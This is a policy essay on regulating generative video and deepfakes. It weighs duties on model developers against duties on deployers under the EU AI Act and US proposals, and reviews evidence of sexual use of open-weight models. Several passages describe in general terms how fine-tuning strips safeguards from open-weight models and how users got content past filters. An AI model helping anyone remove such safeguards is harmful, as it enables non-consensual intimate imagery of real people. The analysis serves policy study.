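# Regulating generative video: duties on model developers and duties on those who deploy the models

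## How a generated video is made, spread and regulated

Generative video models are neural networks that turn a written prompt, a still image or an existing clip into new video, often with sound. Film-makers, advertisers and hobbyists use them for creative work. Other people use them to make deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. Some deepfakes imitate politicians. Others are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude depictions of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes wholly synthetic material.

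*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150. More than half of the states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign media, and nearly all prohibit intimate deepfakes. The European Union regulates the same technology mainly through its AI Act, in force since August 2024. Some of these laws bind the company that trains a model, while others bind the firm that runs an app, the person who makes a clip, or the social platform that shows it.

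### From training data to viewer

The developer of a video model first collects a very large stock of clips and images, usually with text describing them, and decides what to leave out. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it produces. In a diffusion model, a common design, the network learns to reconstruct clips to which the developer has added random noise. When someone types a prompt, the model turns pure noise into a clip that fits the words. The training material largely determines what the model can depict, so a model trained on a great deal of pornography can generate more of it without further work.

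Developers can add safeguards after this stage by training the model to refuse certain requests or by applying unlearning, which refers to methods that suppress an ability the model already has. Many also ask outsiders to try to get the model to produce harmful results before the public does, which is called red-teaming.

An ordinary user can do nothing with a trained network alone. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents, and found that many blurred the distinction between an AI model and an AI system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the layout of the network), while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under Recital 97 in the preamble to the AI Act, a model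 needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*).

The distinction between a model and the system built on it can decide who answers for a harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held them responsible, rather than the makers of the underlying model, because components of the app had led the model to produce the material. A remedy aimed at the system can also miss a problem inside the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the personal data may have stayed in the model.

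Other people can then fine-tune the developer's model, which means training it further on a small dataset to add or change an ability. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that a person can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and that the original developer need not know how or why others do so. Fine-tuners often publish their variants on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where other users download them, change them again and upload the result. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, trace the chain for open models from the developer to the model-sharing site, the modifier, the app, the individual user and finally the platform where the clip appears. They call developers and sharing sites bottlenecks because a few of each supply a much larger number of modifiers,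 apps and users.

App operators wrap a model in an interface and offer it for a purpose, which may be abusive. A nudifier, for example, turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude or sexual image or video. The user supplies a prompt or a photograph, receives a file and may post it on a social platform, where viewers see it. The chain also depends on app stores, hosting companies, payment firms and search engines, which neither make the clip nor show it. Curl and Rozenshtein's map of the AI industry starts earlier, with chip makers, cloud computing firms and data suppliers, but laws on generated video mostly concern the stages from the model developer onwards.

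### Hosted and open-weight models

How others can use a video model depends partly on how its developer releases it. A hosted model runs only on its operator's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which ranks models by blind user votes, listed Kling 3.0, Google's Veo 3.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 without published weights and Lightricks' LTX-2.3 with them. A developer may use both forms of release. Alibaba published the weights of its Wan 2.1 and 2.2 models, but the same leaderboard does not label its later Wan 2.6 as open-weights.

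Later open releases listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* include MiniMax H3 from July 2026, LTX-2.5 from August and Pika H3 Flex from October. In November, ifanr's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) reported that the company Sand.ai planned an open release of MAGI-2, which had outranked Seedance 2.5 at turning still images into video. If Sand.ai goes ahead, people will be able to download one of the strongest image-to-video models.

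When OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it kept the model on its own servers, which let it apply safeguards throughout the service. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI reported that it had filtered sexual material from the training data, arranged independent red-teaming, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked finished images, required registration with a verified email address, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the service. Researchers later got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of chosen individuals at scale. Four months after DALL-E 2 launched, Stability AI published the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a user agreement and a content filter. Stability AI could not effectively enforce the terms, and anyone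 who downloaded the model could disable the filter. Hosting a model does not guarantee that abuse will be prevented, since users of xAI's hosted Grok made NCII in large quantities in late December 2025.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use centrally, check who the users are, enforce its terms or recall the copies. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous version of its language model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights users download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

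The parties involved in making and spreading a generated video can prevent or undo harm in different ways, and publishing the model's weights affects some of these ways more than others.

| Step | Who can take it | Effect | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | Model developer | The model learns little of the unwanted material | Survives, though enough fine-tuning can teach the ability back |
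| Train refusals or unlearn an ability | Model developer | The model declines a request or performs it badly | Survives weakly; fine-tuning can undo it |
| Check prompts and outputs | Operator of a hosted model or app | Blocks a request, or a finished clip, before delivery | Lost when the model runs on a user's own computer |
| Mark files | Model developer or app operator | Helps to trace a clip to its source | Uncertain; a mark that the surrounding software adds is lost with that software |
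| Identify, log and suspend users | Operator of a hosted model or app | Deters abuse and leaves evidence | Lost to the developer |
| Patch or withdraw the model | Operator of a hosted model | Stops the next abusive clip | Lost for every copy already downloaded |
| Delist models | Model-sharing site | Ends new downloads from that site | Still possible, but earlier copies remain in use |
| Remove posts | Social platform | Ends circulation on that platform | Unaffected |

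The only safeguards that come with a downloaded model are those built into its weights, and even these can be removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier to remove than those of closed ones. Many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, so the concern is with determined abusers. Filtering a model's training data appears to give more lasting protection than adding safeguards after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers filtered text on biological hazards from a language model's training data. The model was over ten times more resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. That result concerns text, and Kamachee and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet fully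 understand this relationship in diffusion models. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them difficult.

Watermarks belong in a separate category because they help after misuse has occurred. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) states that they make a model's output less anonymous, but they do not prevent misuse, and sophisticated attackers often get around them.

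### One clip, made twice

Suppose a man copies a photograph of a colleague from her social media page and wants an intimate video of her. He opens an account on a hosted service, uploads the photograph and types a request. The company that runs the service receives both before any video exists, so it can refuse. If its filter misses the request, the company can still check the finished clip before delivering it. If that check fails too, a company that keeps logs still has his account details, the photograph, the request and the result. It can close the account, correct the filter, look for other victims of the same user and respond to a police order. If the service is a separate app that sends requests to a developer's model through an API, the developer may be able to see the request as well, though perhaps without the man's name. Neither company can retrieve the file from his computer.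 If he posts it, the social platform can remove the post and examine the account that posted it.

Now suppose that he downloads an open-weight model and a variant that a stranger has fine-tuned for sexual content, and runs them on his own computer. The developer does not know about the clip. The model-sharing site may have a record of the download, but it looks like thousands of others and contains nothing about his colleague. The stranger may be an anonymous account in another country. No operator handles the request, so nobody can refuse it and nobody else has a log of it. Once the clip comes to light, the site can delist the variant and the developer can filter the data for its next model more strictly, but neither step affects the copy on his machine.

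The social platform is therefore the first company that could learn of the clip, and only if he posts it there and somebody recognises or reports it. If he sends it privately to people at work, his colleague may learn of it before any company does. The police can still investigate him, starting from the people who received the clip.

Many services fall between these two versions. An operator can download open weights, install them on its own servers and sell access through a website. Nudifiers can work this way. The original developer knows as little as before, but there is again an operator that can identify customers, check photographs and refuse requests. An operator that sells abusive content probably does not want to do any of this.

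### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. In the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then, under their own name or trademark, places it on the EU market or puts the system into service. It makes no difference whether they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

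The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these roles to Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers to mark generated content and deployers to disclose deepfakes. Having authority over a system means being responsible for deciding to use it and how to use it, even without technical control. An advertising agency that puts a celebrity deepfake in a campaign is therefore a deployer. Its animators are not separate deployers, and neither is a client that only commissions the advertisement and has no control over how the agency uses AI. A firm that modifies another company's generative system, for example by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system.

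Several parties in the chain have neither role. A person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity does not have a deployer's duties unless they regularly earn money from the activity, though other laws still apply. A platform that only disseminates other people's content is not a deployer, but the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may impose other duties. A developer that publishes a model with no system around it is also outside Article 50. The Act defines distributors as those who make AI *systems* available, so a site that offers bare models for download does not obviously qualify. Even the new prohibitions concerning NCII and CSAM, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, cover AI systems.

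Elsewhere, the Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer of a large video model can therefore be a provider with these duties even if it never runs an app. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an open-source licence may lift some of these duties under certain conditions. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, must still assess and reduce that risk.

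### Four questions for any rule

Laws and enforcement actions on generated video differ so much in form that a comparison needs fixed points. Four questions serve for all of them:

1. Whom does the rule name? A duty on providers of AI systems falls on different companies from a duty on social platforms, and a party that no definition covers has no duty under that rule, however large its part in the harm.
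2. Can that party prevent the harm? This depends on timing as well as on technical means, because a company may have had the power to act before a release or a post and have lost it since.
3. Can an authority reach it? The AI Act, for example, extends to providers outside the Union if people use the output of their systems there, but a regulator still has to identify the firm and have some hold over it, such as assets, staff or a market that it would not want to lose.
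4. What has happened to it so far? Fines, court orders, prosecutions, settlements and withdrawals from a market all count as evidence, and so does a long period in which none of them has occurred.

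## The arguments for regulating the model and for regulating its use

Lawmakers deciding whom to regulate usually look first at the model layer, where developers train, safeguard and release a model, and the application layer, where operators offer it for a purpose and people use it. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "upstream" for work on the model itself, such as whether it can produce harmful content, and "downstream" for the older practice of judging a system where it operates. An engineer assessing a self-driving car, for example, considers the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. Few writers on deepfakes would regulate only one layer, but they disagree about which should carry the main burden.

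### The case for duties on developers

Much of this argument rests on how few developers there are. In *Combatting deepfakes*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, Miotti and Wasil (2024) describe a supply chain that begins with a handful of companies able to build powerful models and ends with billions of people who could make a deepfake. An authority can inspect the companies but cannot supervise everyone who might use their models. Wang and Barocas, who generally prefer to regulate uses, also observe that upstream providers are few and have immense market power.

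The handful of developers has grown since 2024, however. Alibaba, Lightricks and others have published the weights of video models, and a government may have little power over a developer abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein add that where new firms can enter easily, rules that bind only established ones may shift activity to less scrupulous providers. Defenders of developer duties can answer that training a model still costs far more than adapting one. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Developers will probably remain much fewer than the people who adapt their models, but this does little to help a regulator that cannot enforce its rules against them.

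Developers also act before anyone else in the chain, when harm can still be prevented. Miotti and Wasil cite a New Jersey high school where, in October 2023, more than 30 girls learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. According to press reports, the girls did not know exactly who had made the images or whether copies still existed. Damages and takedowns do little in such a case. Curl and Rozenshtein note that when rules apply only after harm occurs, victims bear the initial losses and must then seek compensation through slow and expensive procedures.

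Developers act early, when they know least about how a model will be used. Wang and Barocas point out that courts rarely impose liability for harm that a defendant could not foresee, and the developer of a general model cannot foresee most of its uses. They criticise California's SB 1047 on this ground, because it would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". In their view, nobody can judge this without knowing how people will deploy the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harms, so the veto did not settle the question for deepfakes. The foreseeability objection is weak for sexual deepfakes. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky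 (2026) argue in *Deepfake Liability* that this abuse has become so common that no developer of image or video tools can call it unexpected. The objection is stronger for political clips, because a developer cannot know in advance which ones will mislead people.

Some safeguards can only be applied during training, because the developer alone decides what the model learns from. An app operator can later block a request but cannot change what the model was trained on. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large image dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it, but no law had required it to check the images for such material. Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to guarantee that their training data contained no illegal material and to face liability if they had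 not used reasonable techniques to ensure this.

However, other people can restore a removed ability or strip out a safeguard. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which even fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened safeguards. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer that friction, a minor obstacle, puts off people who act on impulse. Many makers of sexual deepfakes are teenagers, and few of them will retrain a model. This answer holds only while altered copies are hard to find, because once one skilled person publishes a copy without safeguards, everyone else can download it.

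The last step in the argument is that the people and companies that adapt and offer models are too numerous to regulate directly, and are often anonymous. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. During 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, rose from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000. Most of these are ordinary businesses, but an operator selling abusive images has a strong reason to hide its identity.

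Such an operator still needs customers, payment services, hosting and a way for people to find the service. Authorities can put pressure on those intermediaries without learning the operator's name. The counterargument is that intermediaries step in only once the service exists, must distinguish it from lawful ones, and may see it move to a less careful competitor. Even so, Miotti and Wasil proposed spreading the burden beyond developers. They recommended negligence liability for developers and for companies that provide models or computing power, together with criminal penalties for people who make or spread deepfakes.

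### The case for regulating use

The argument for regulating use is that the same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on the context. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compared an AI model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes. They criticised companies, researchers and policymakers for treating safety as a property of the model. Two intimate generated videos may differ only in whether the person shown consented, and consent is not visible in the file. A fake speech by a politician may be satire on a comedy channel and fraud in an advertisement. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California partly because, as Curl and Rozenshtein explain, the laws' broad wording could discourage parody and satire.

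In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. CSAM is the clearest counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor, since its production is harmful in every context. Wang and Barocas keep the general rule of regulating use, but would accept rules on the technology itself where three conditions hold: rules on conduct are demonstrably impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They name intimate deepfakes of real people as a candidate, because the harm is immediate and the deepfakes are cheap to make and can be produced at scale. They mention requiring image generators to filter out such material, though they concede that current technical filters have not been totally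 successful. The two sides therefore disagree less about intimate deepfakes than their general positions suggest.

A general model also has many lawful uses. Film-makers can age an actor or stage a dangerous stunt safely, and teachers can show pupils a re-creation of a past event. Wang and Barocas note that courts do not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024, when he urged lawmakers to regulate applications rather than general-purpose technology.

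Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that a product's lawful uses do not excuse its maker from building in safeguards. A handgun is a lawful product, but a court would consider a design defect claim against a manufacturer that sold one without a safety to children. Those who favor regulating use can answer that safeguards on a video model also burden its honest users. A filter that refuses to generate realistic people may block a historical reconstruction, and a system that can trace every clip must keep records on everyone who makes one. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues partly accept this, since tracing could discourage creative work, and they suggest that firms trace only images and videos of real people.

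Another argument is that duties on developers fall hardest on open research. Miotti and Wasil listed API access, which the provider can withdraw, among the reasonable measures for preventing abuse, and in their worked examples malicious users could reach deepfake tools only through an API. Requiring API access would in practice prohibit developers from publishing capable image and video models. Williams and colleagues take a milder position, but they also find that many possible upstream duties would be impractical for open models. They warn that developers may respond by forbidding modification altogether, which would entrench the largest companies.

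Lawmakers could adjust the duty to how a model is released, and Williams and colleagues recommend some flexibility of this kind. A developer that publishes weights can still filter its data and test how easily others can reverse its safeguards. Critics will reply that even a modest duty is risky for a small laboratory while nobody can say how much filtering is enough; Curl and Rozenshtein say "safe enough" is extremely difficult to define. Lighter duties for developers that publish their weights would also give companies a reason to publish them to avoid the heavier duties.

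The remaining premise, as much moral as practical, is that the person who makes or spreads the clip is the wrongdoer. In the Mercatus Center's *The Deepfake Challenge*, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball argues for civil or criminal liability after the fact for users who disseminate certain kinds of content, such as non-consensual sexual material. He opposes advance requirements on developers and platforms because nobody yet knows whether they can stop deceptive content, and an unachievable mandate creates only an illusion of safety. He found that almost all state deepfake laws at the time imposed liability after the fact. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that such laws also help by marking certain conduct as unacceptable while people are still forming habits around a new tool.

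Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues consider user liability close to useless because many makers of deepfakes are anonymous or abroad, and teenagers seldom have money to pay damages. However, they also note that the person who spread an image may be easier to identify than the person who made it, because sharing is a social act. In one case they describe, a boy gained access to a classmate's private Instagram account, copied her pictures, generated sexual images from them and shared these in a Snapchat group. He was easy to find and was sued. User liability seems strongest in cases like this, where victim and perpetrator know each other, and weakest against a stranger who posts from an unknown account.

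### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, offers a way to compare these arguments. Under its least-cost-avoider principle, liability belongs with the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. This gives that party a reason to act and keeps society's spending on prevention as low as possible. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, who regards AI developers as the cheapest cost avoiders because they know most about the defects of their products. Curl and Rozenshtein consider the principle a useful starting point but expect reasonable people to disagree about which party it makes liable. In cases of deliberate misuse, they think it may be the user.

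An example with invented numbers helps show why the answer changes. Suppose people use a video model to make 1,000 intimate deepfakes in a year, and a court would value the harm from each at $20,000. Each party below can take one measure. In the hosted version of the example, one company runs the model. In the open-weight version, most abusers run it on their own computers or through operators that ignore the law.

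| Measure (all figures invented) | Yearly cost | Clips stopped, hosted | Cost per clip, hosted | Clips stopped, open-weight | Cost per clip, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer filters the training data | $4 million | 500 | $8,000 | 400 | $10,000 |
| Operators check photographs, prompts and finished clips | $1 million | 800 | $1,250 | 40 | $25,000 |
| Social platforms detect and remove posts | $1.5 million | 100 | $15,000 | 100 | $15,000 |

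For the hosted model, the operator is the cheapest avoider. Its checks leave 200 abusive clips. If data filtering would stop half of those, the developer would spend $4 million to prevent 100 clips, or $40,000 each. That is twice the harm avoided, so imposing a duty on the developer as well would cost more than it saved. For the open-weight model, the operators who obey the law handle so few of the abusive clips that their checks cost more than the harm they prevent. The developer is then the cheapest avoider, at $10,000 per clip.

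That second result depends heavily on how many clips filtering stops. At $4 million a year, filtering pays for itself only if it stops at least 200 clips. If fine-tuners restore the missing ability so easily that filtering stops only 150, the cost rises to about $26,700 per clip, and the social platform becomes the cheapest avoider. Much of the dispute over open models is therefore an empirical one about how well filtering survives modification.

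The table omits the user, who could prevent the harm at no cost by not making the clip. The principle works only if liability changes what people do, and a user who expects never to be caught will ignore it. The figures also leave out lawful work that a filter spoils, the privacy that customers lose to logging, and the usefulness of one platform's detection tools against clips from every model. This kind of calculation also does not settle who *ought* to pay. For harms that do not depend on context, such as CSAM, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability across the chain may be appropriate. Under that rule, a victim can recover the whole sum from any responsible party, and the parties then divide it among themselves.

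### Positions in between

Most recent proposals try to regulate both the model and its use. Williams and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concentrate on "downstream developers", who fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. These developers can undo safeguards that the law required of the original developer, and the original developer cannot predict every modification, so regulating only one of them leaves a gap.

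They recommend three steps. Governments should begin with voluntary guidance. When governments regulate the original developers, they should require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and to add safeguards where feasible. Finally, governments should monitor the modifiers, and impose duties on them only if serious harm continues. Those duties would apply to someone who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk. That person would have to register with an authority and show that the change was safe or that new safeguards made up for it.

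This order of steps suits a technology that many people modify harmlessly, and it avoids burdening start-ups without evidence. It suits intimate deepfakes less well, because a person who trains a model on pornography to sell the result will not register, and the proposed duties would not apply at all if the original video model lies outside the regulated group. If only the original developer has duties, a company could also evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent may not do.

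Another proposal would regulate the company instead of the model. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, who argued in 2025 for duties on large AI companies, such as those whose spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. This avoids one weakness of technical thresholds, which Wang and Barocas criticise because the computing power used in training is a poor indicator of harm and quickly goes out of date. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, partly follows this approach. It allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report safety incidents or to follow its own safety framework. Ball's support for regulating companies is consistent with his opposition to developer mandates on deepfakes, because the proposal addresses the dangers of the most advanced AI. For generated video, a spending threshold would probably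 cover Google and OpenAI but could miss a small company whose open-weight model is more useful to abusers.

In a 2026 article, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose using existing US product liability law against developers. The US Federal Trade Commission had moved towards a similar position in 2024, when it proposed to widen its rule on impersonation fraud and referred to upstream actors "best positioned to halt unlawful use of their tools". Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues ask courts to find a design defect, which would not require agency action. A product has a design defect if it is dangerous as designed, even if nothing went wrong in its manufacture. Courts usually test for this by asking whether the maker left out a cost-effective safety measure.

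On their account, a generative tool is defective if a person can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people anonymously, immediately and without leaving a trace. A developer can avoid this in two ways, and they would like to see both:

- **Traceability.** The company can connect a sexual deepfake to the person who made it, for instance through a watermark combined with a registered account or an IP address. They point to Synthesia, a video company that keeps a record of every clip its customers make.
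- **Non-identifiability.** The tool does not place recognisable people in sexual content. A company could permit such content only from text prompts and refuse uploaded photographs. Since a prompt can name a celebrity, it would presumably need a filter for names as well.

The standard depends on context, so a developer would not have to trace a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair. A company that had taken reasonable precautions would not be penalised even if a harmful clip got through. The proposal is therefore narrower than its title suggests, because it would penalise missing safeguards rather than every bad result.

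The developer's duty would extend to women and girls who never used the product, because they are foreseeable victims. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible when a child fires it, and the authors apply the same reasoning to an unsafe tool. A victim could claim compensation or ask for disgorgement, which would make the company give up its gains. Those gains might be only the money it saved by omitting safeguards or, on a harsher view, all its profits from the unsafe product. The authors call disgorgement an extreme solution but think the harm to children may justify it.

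The proposal faces several legal obstacles, most of which it acknowledges. US courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as one in 2025 for claims about defects in the app. Developers will argue that the user caused the harm. Courts usually compensate emotional harm only when it follows a physical injury, and the hope is that judges will make an exception where someone has misused the plaintiff's own image. Political deepfakes fall largely outside the proposal, because harm to democracy has no individual victim who can sue.

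Open-weight models are the most serious problem for manufacturer liability. The article offers three answers. Courts could exempt the original company and hold liable whoever removed the safeguards, they could treat a licence that forbids removal as sufficient care, or they could rely on the skill that removal requires. Under the first, the victim must sue people she may never identify. The second achieves little once people have the files, as Stability AI's experience with Stable Diffusion shows. The third fails when someone publishes the altered version, as do other measures that only make misuse harder. Wang and Barocas identify a related difficulty in product law. The supplier of a component is normally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. Fine-tuning changes the component, so a court may be unable to separate the original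 developer's contribution from the modifier's. Manufacturer liability therefore has its best prospects against companies that run their own models, whose safeguards also cost the least.

### What each side expects from the cases

If the advocates of developer duties are right, enforcement against applications will always be late. Authorities will close one nudifier and find another running on the same weights, and platforms will remove clips that people have already saved. Models whose developers filtered out sexual material before release will probably attract less abuse than models trained on it, even after fine-tuners have had time to work on both. Companies with hosted models will probably act mainly when liability or public anger pushes them to.

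Advocates of regulating use expect abuse to concentrate in a limited number of services and sites that cater to it. They therefore expect action against those services and identifiable users to reduce harm without changes to general models. They also expect duties on developers to bind mostly companies that were already careful, block lawful work, and leave determined abusers with models from elsewhere. Curl and Rozenshtein's approach implies that results depend on how closely a rule matches the harm and the party able to prevent it. This forecast would lose credibility if hosted services with cheap checks available proved as hard to police as open-weight models.

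## Open-weight video models: what developers' choices changed

The argument for duties on developers depends on the assumption that their decisions before release affect how much people later abuse a model. Kamachee and colleagues examined this assumption for video and concluded that a developer foreseeably contributes to harm if it trains a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, adds too few safeguards after training, and then publishes the weights. They drew on counts of how people use open models, a comparison between versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, and a review of what developers disclosed about their safeguards.

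### Counting sexual and other uses

The team first searched Hugging Face for general-purpose models from 2024 or later that make video from text, images or other video. They kept those with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025 and grouped each model with its versions and derivatives, which gave ten families. To find places to measure use, they explored more than 50 websites, apps, Discord servers and Telegram groups, but most offered no way to count results by model. They settled on Civitai, six subreddits (topic forums on Reddit) and a separate site that archives material from Civitai. Three of the subreddits are for sexual AI content and three for other AI images and video, and each has more than 100,000 members.

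In November 2025 the researchers searched these places for each model's name and common abbreviations. On Civitai and the archive, they searched for models with the sexual-content filter off and then on, and counted the difference as sexual results. For videos on Civitai, they used three explicit search terms to find sexual clips and an empty search with the filter on to count the rest.

They then calculated each family's share of the hits among the ten, separately for sexual and other content, and divided the sexual share by the other share. Wan 2.x had 40.08 per cent of the hits in the sexual subreddits and 15.79 per cent in the others, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. The two shares are percentages of different totals, so Wan's ratio does not mean that people use it for sexual content 2.5 times as often as for anything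 else.

| Model family | Reddit hits, other / sexual | Ratio | Models on Civitai and archive, other / sexual | Ratio | Videos on Civitai, other / sexual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8% / 40.1% | 2.54 | 41.2% / 62.0% | 1.50 | 90.6% / 94.1% | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24.0% / 45.5% | 1.90 | 8.8% / 7.8% | 0.89 | No data | No data |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 8.7% / 6.0% | 0.70 | 23.7% / 15.9% | 0.67 | 3.3% / 4.9% | 1.48 |
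| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 10.9% / 0.5% | 0.04 | 2.5% / 5.9% | 2.33 | 6.1% / 1.0% | 0.17 |

The other six families had ratios below 1 wherever Kamachee and colleagues could calculate one. They describe all four families in the table as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan exceeds 1 on every measure. Results for the other three depend heavily on the measure. LTX-Video, for example, has the highest ratio of the four among models on Civitai but almost no presence in the sexual subreddits.

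Even for Wan, the Civitai videos weaken the inference. Wan accounts for 94 per cent of the sexual videos there, but also for 91 per cent of the others, so its dominance in sexual video may only reflect its dominance in video generally. This comparison could hardly have shown a large difference, because the ratio of the first share to the second would be only about 1.10 even if Wan accounted for every sexual video. People may choose Wan because it is unusually good at sexual content, or because it is a good free model and some users of any good free model will want sexual content. A developer's filtering decisions matter more if the first explanation is right.

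The method has other weaknesses. A search hit may be a complaint or a question, and hits do not measure how many clips people made. Some model names are ordinary words, so a search for "cosmos" or "mochi" on an AI art forum may return pictures of space or rice cakes, which would lower those models' ratios. The families also serve different purposes. SeedVR2 is designed for restoring existing footage and Nvidia's Cosmos for training robots, so neither would attract much sexual use even without safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues also left out clips made by combining an image generator with add-on software, which account for a substantial part of AI video online, and they looked mainly at English-language sites.

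Their largest assumption is that sexual use in general indicates use for NCII. They avoided searching for NCII itself for legal and ethical reasons. They acknowledge that some AI pornography shows cartoon characters rather than real people, though they found no sign that any of the ten families specialised in it.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from an anonymous forum board where users ask others to make sexual images of people they choose. They identified 24,105 synthetic items, including 8,203 videos. About 60 per cent of the videos showed people who were not celebrities. To find out which models people had used, the researchers ran a commercial detector on five random frames from each video and took the majority result. The detector attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan and 7.3 per cent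 to HunyuanVideo, the next most common.

These figures support Kamachee and colleagues' finding on Wan but not their finding on Stable Video Diffusion. Stable Video Diffusion had the largest share of hits in the sexual subreddits, but it must have produced less than 7.3 per cent of the videos on this board. Either Reddit mentions are a poor guide to abuse, or abusers had moved to newer models. The study covers one forum and depends on a detector that may misattribute some clips, but two different methods point to the same leading model.

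### Stable Diffusion with and without filtering

Kamachee and colleagues examined three generations of Stability AI's image model because counts of current use cannot show what would have happened if a developer had filtered its data. Stability AI trained versions 1.x, released between August and October 2022, on web images that included a substantial amount of pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. It released Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in July 2023 without stating how much sexual material the training data contained.

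The researchers used the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" to search Civitai for images from each generation, and counted the fine-tuned models with a sexual tag. The last column below is calculated from their figures by dividing the number of these models by the ratio.

| Version | Training data | Image search hits | Sexual models | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
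| 1.x | Little filtering | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| 2.x | Adult content filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | About 900 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

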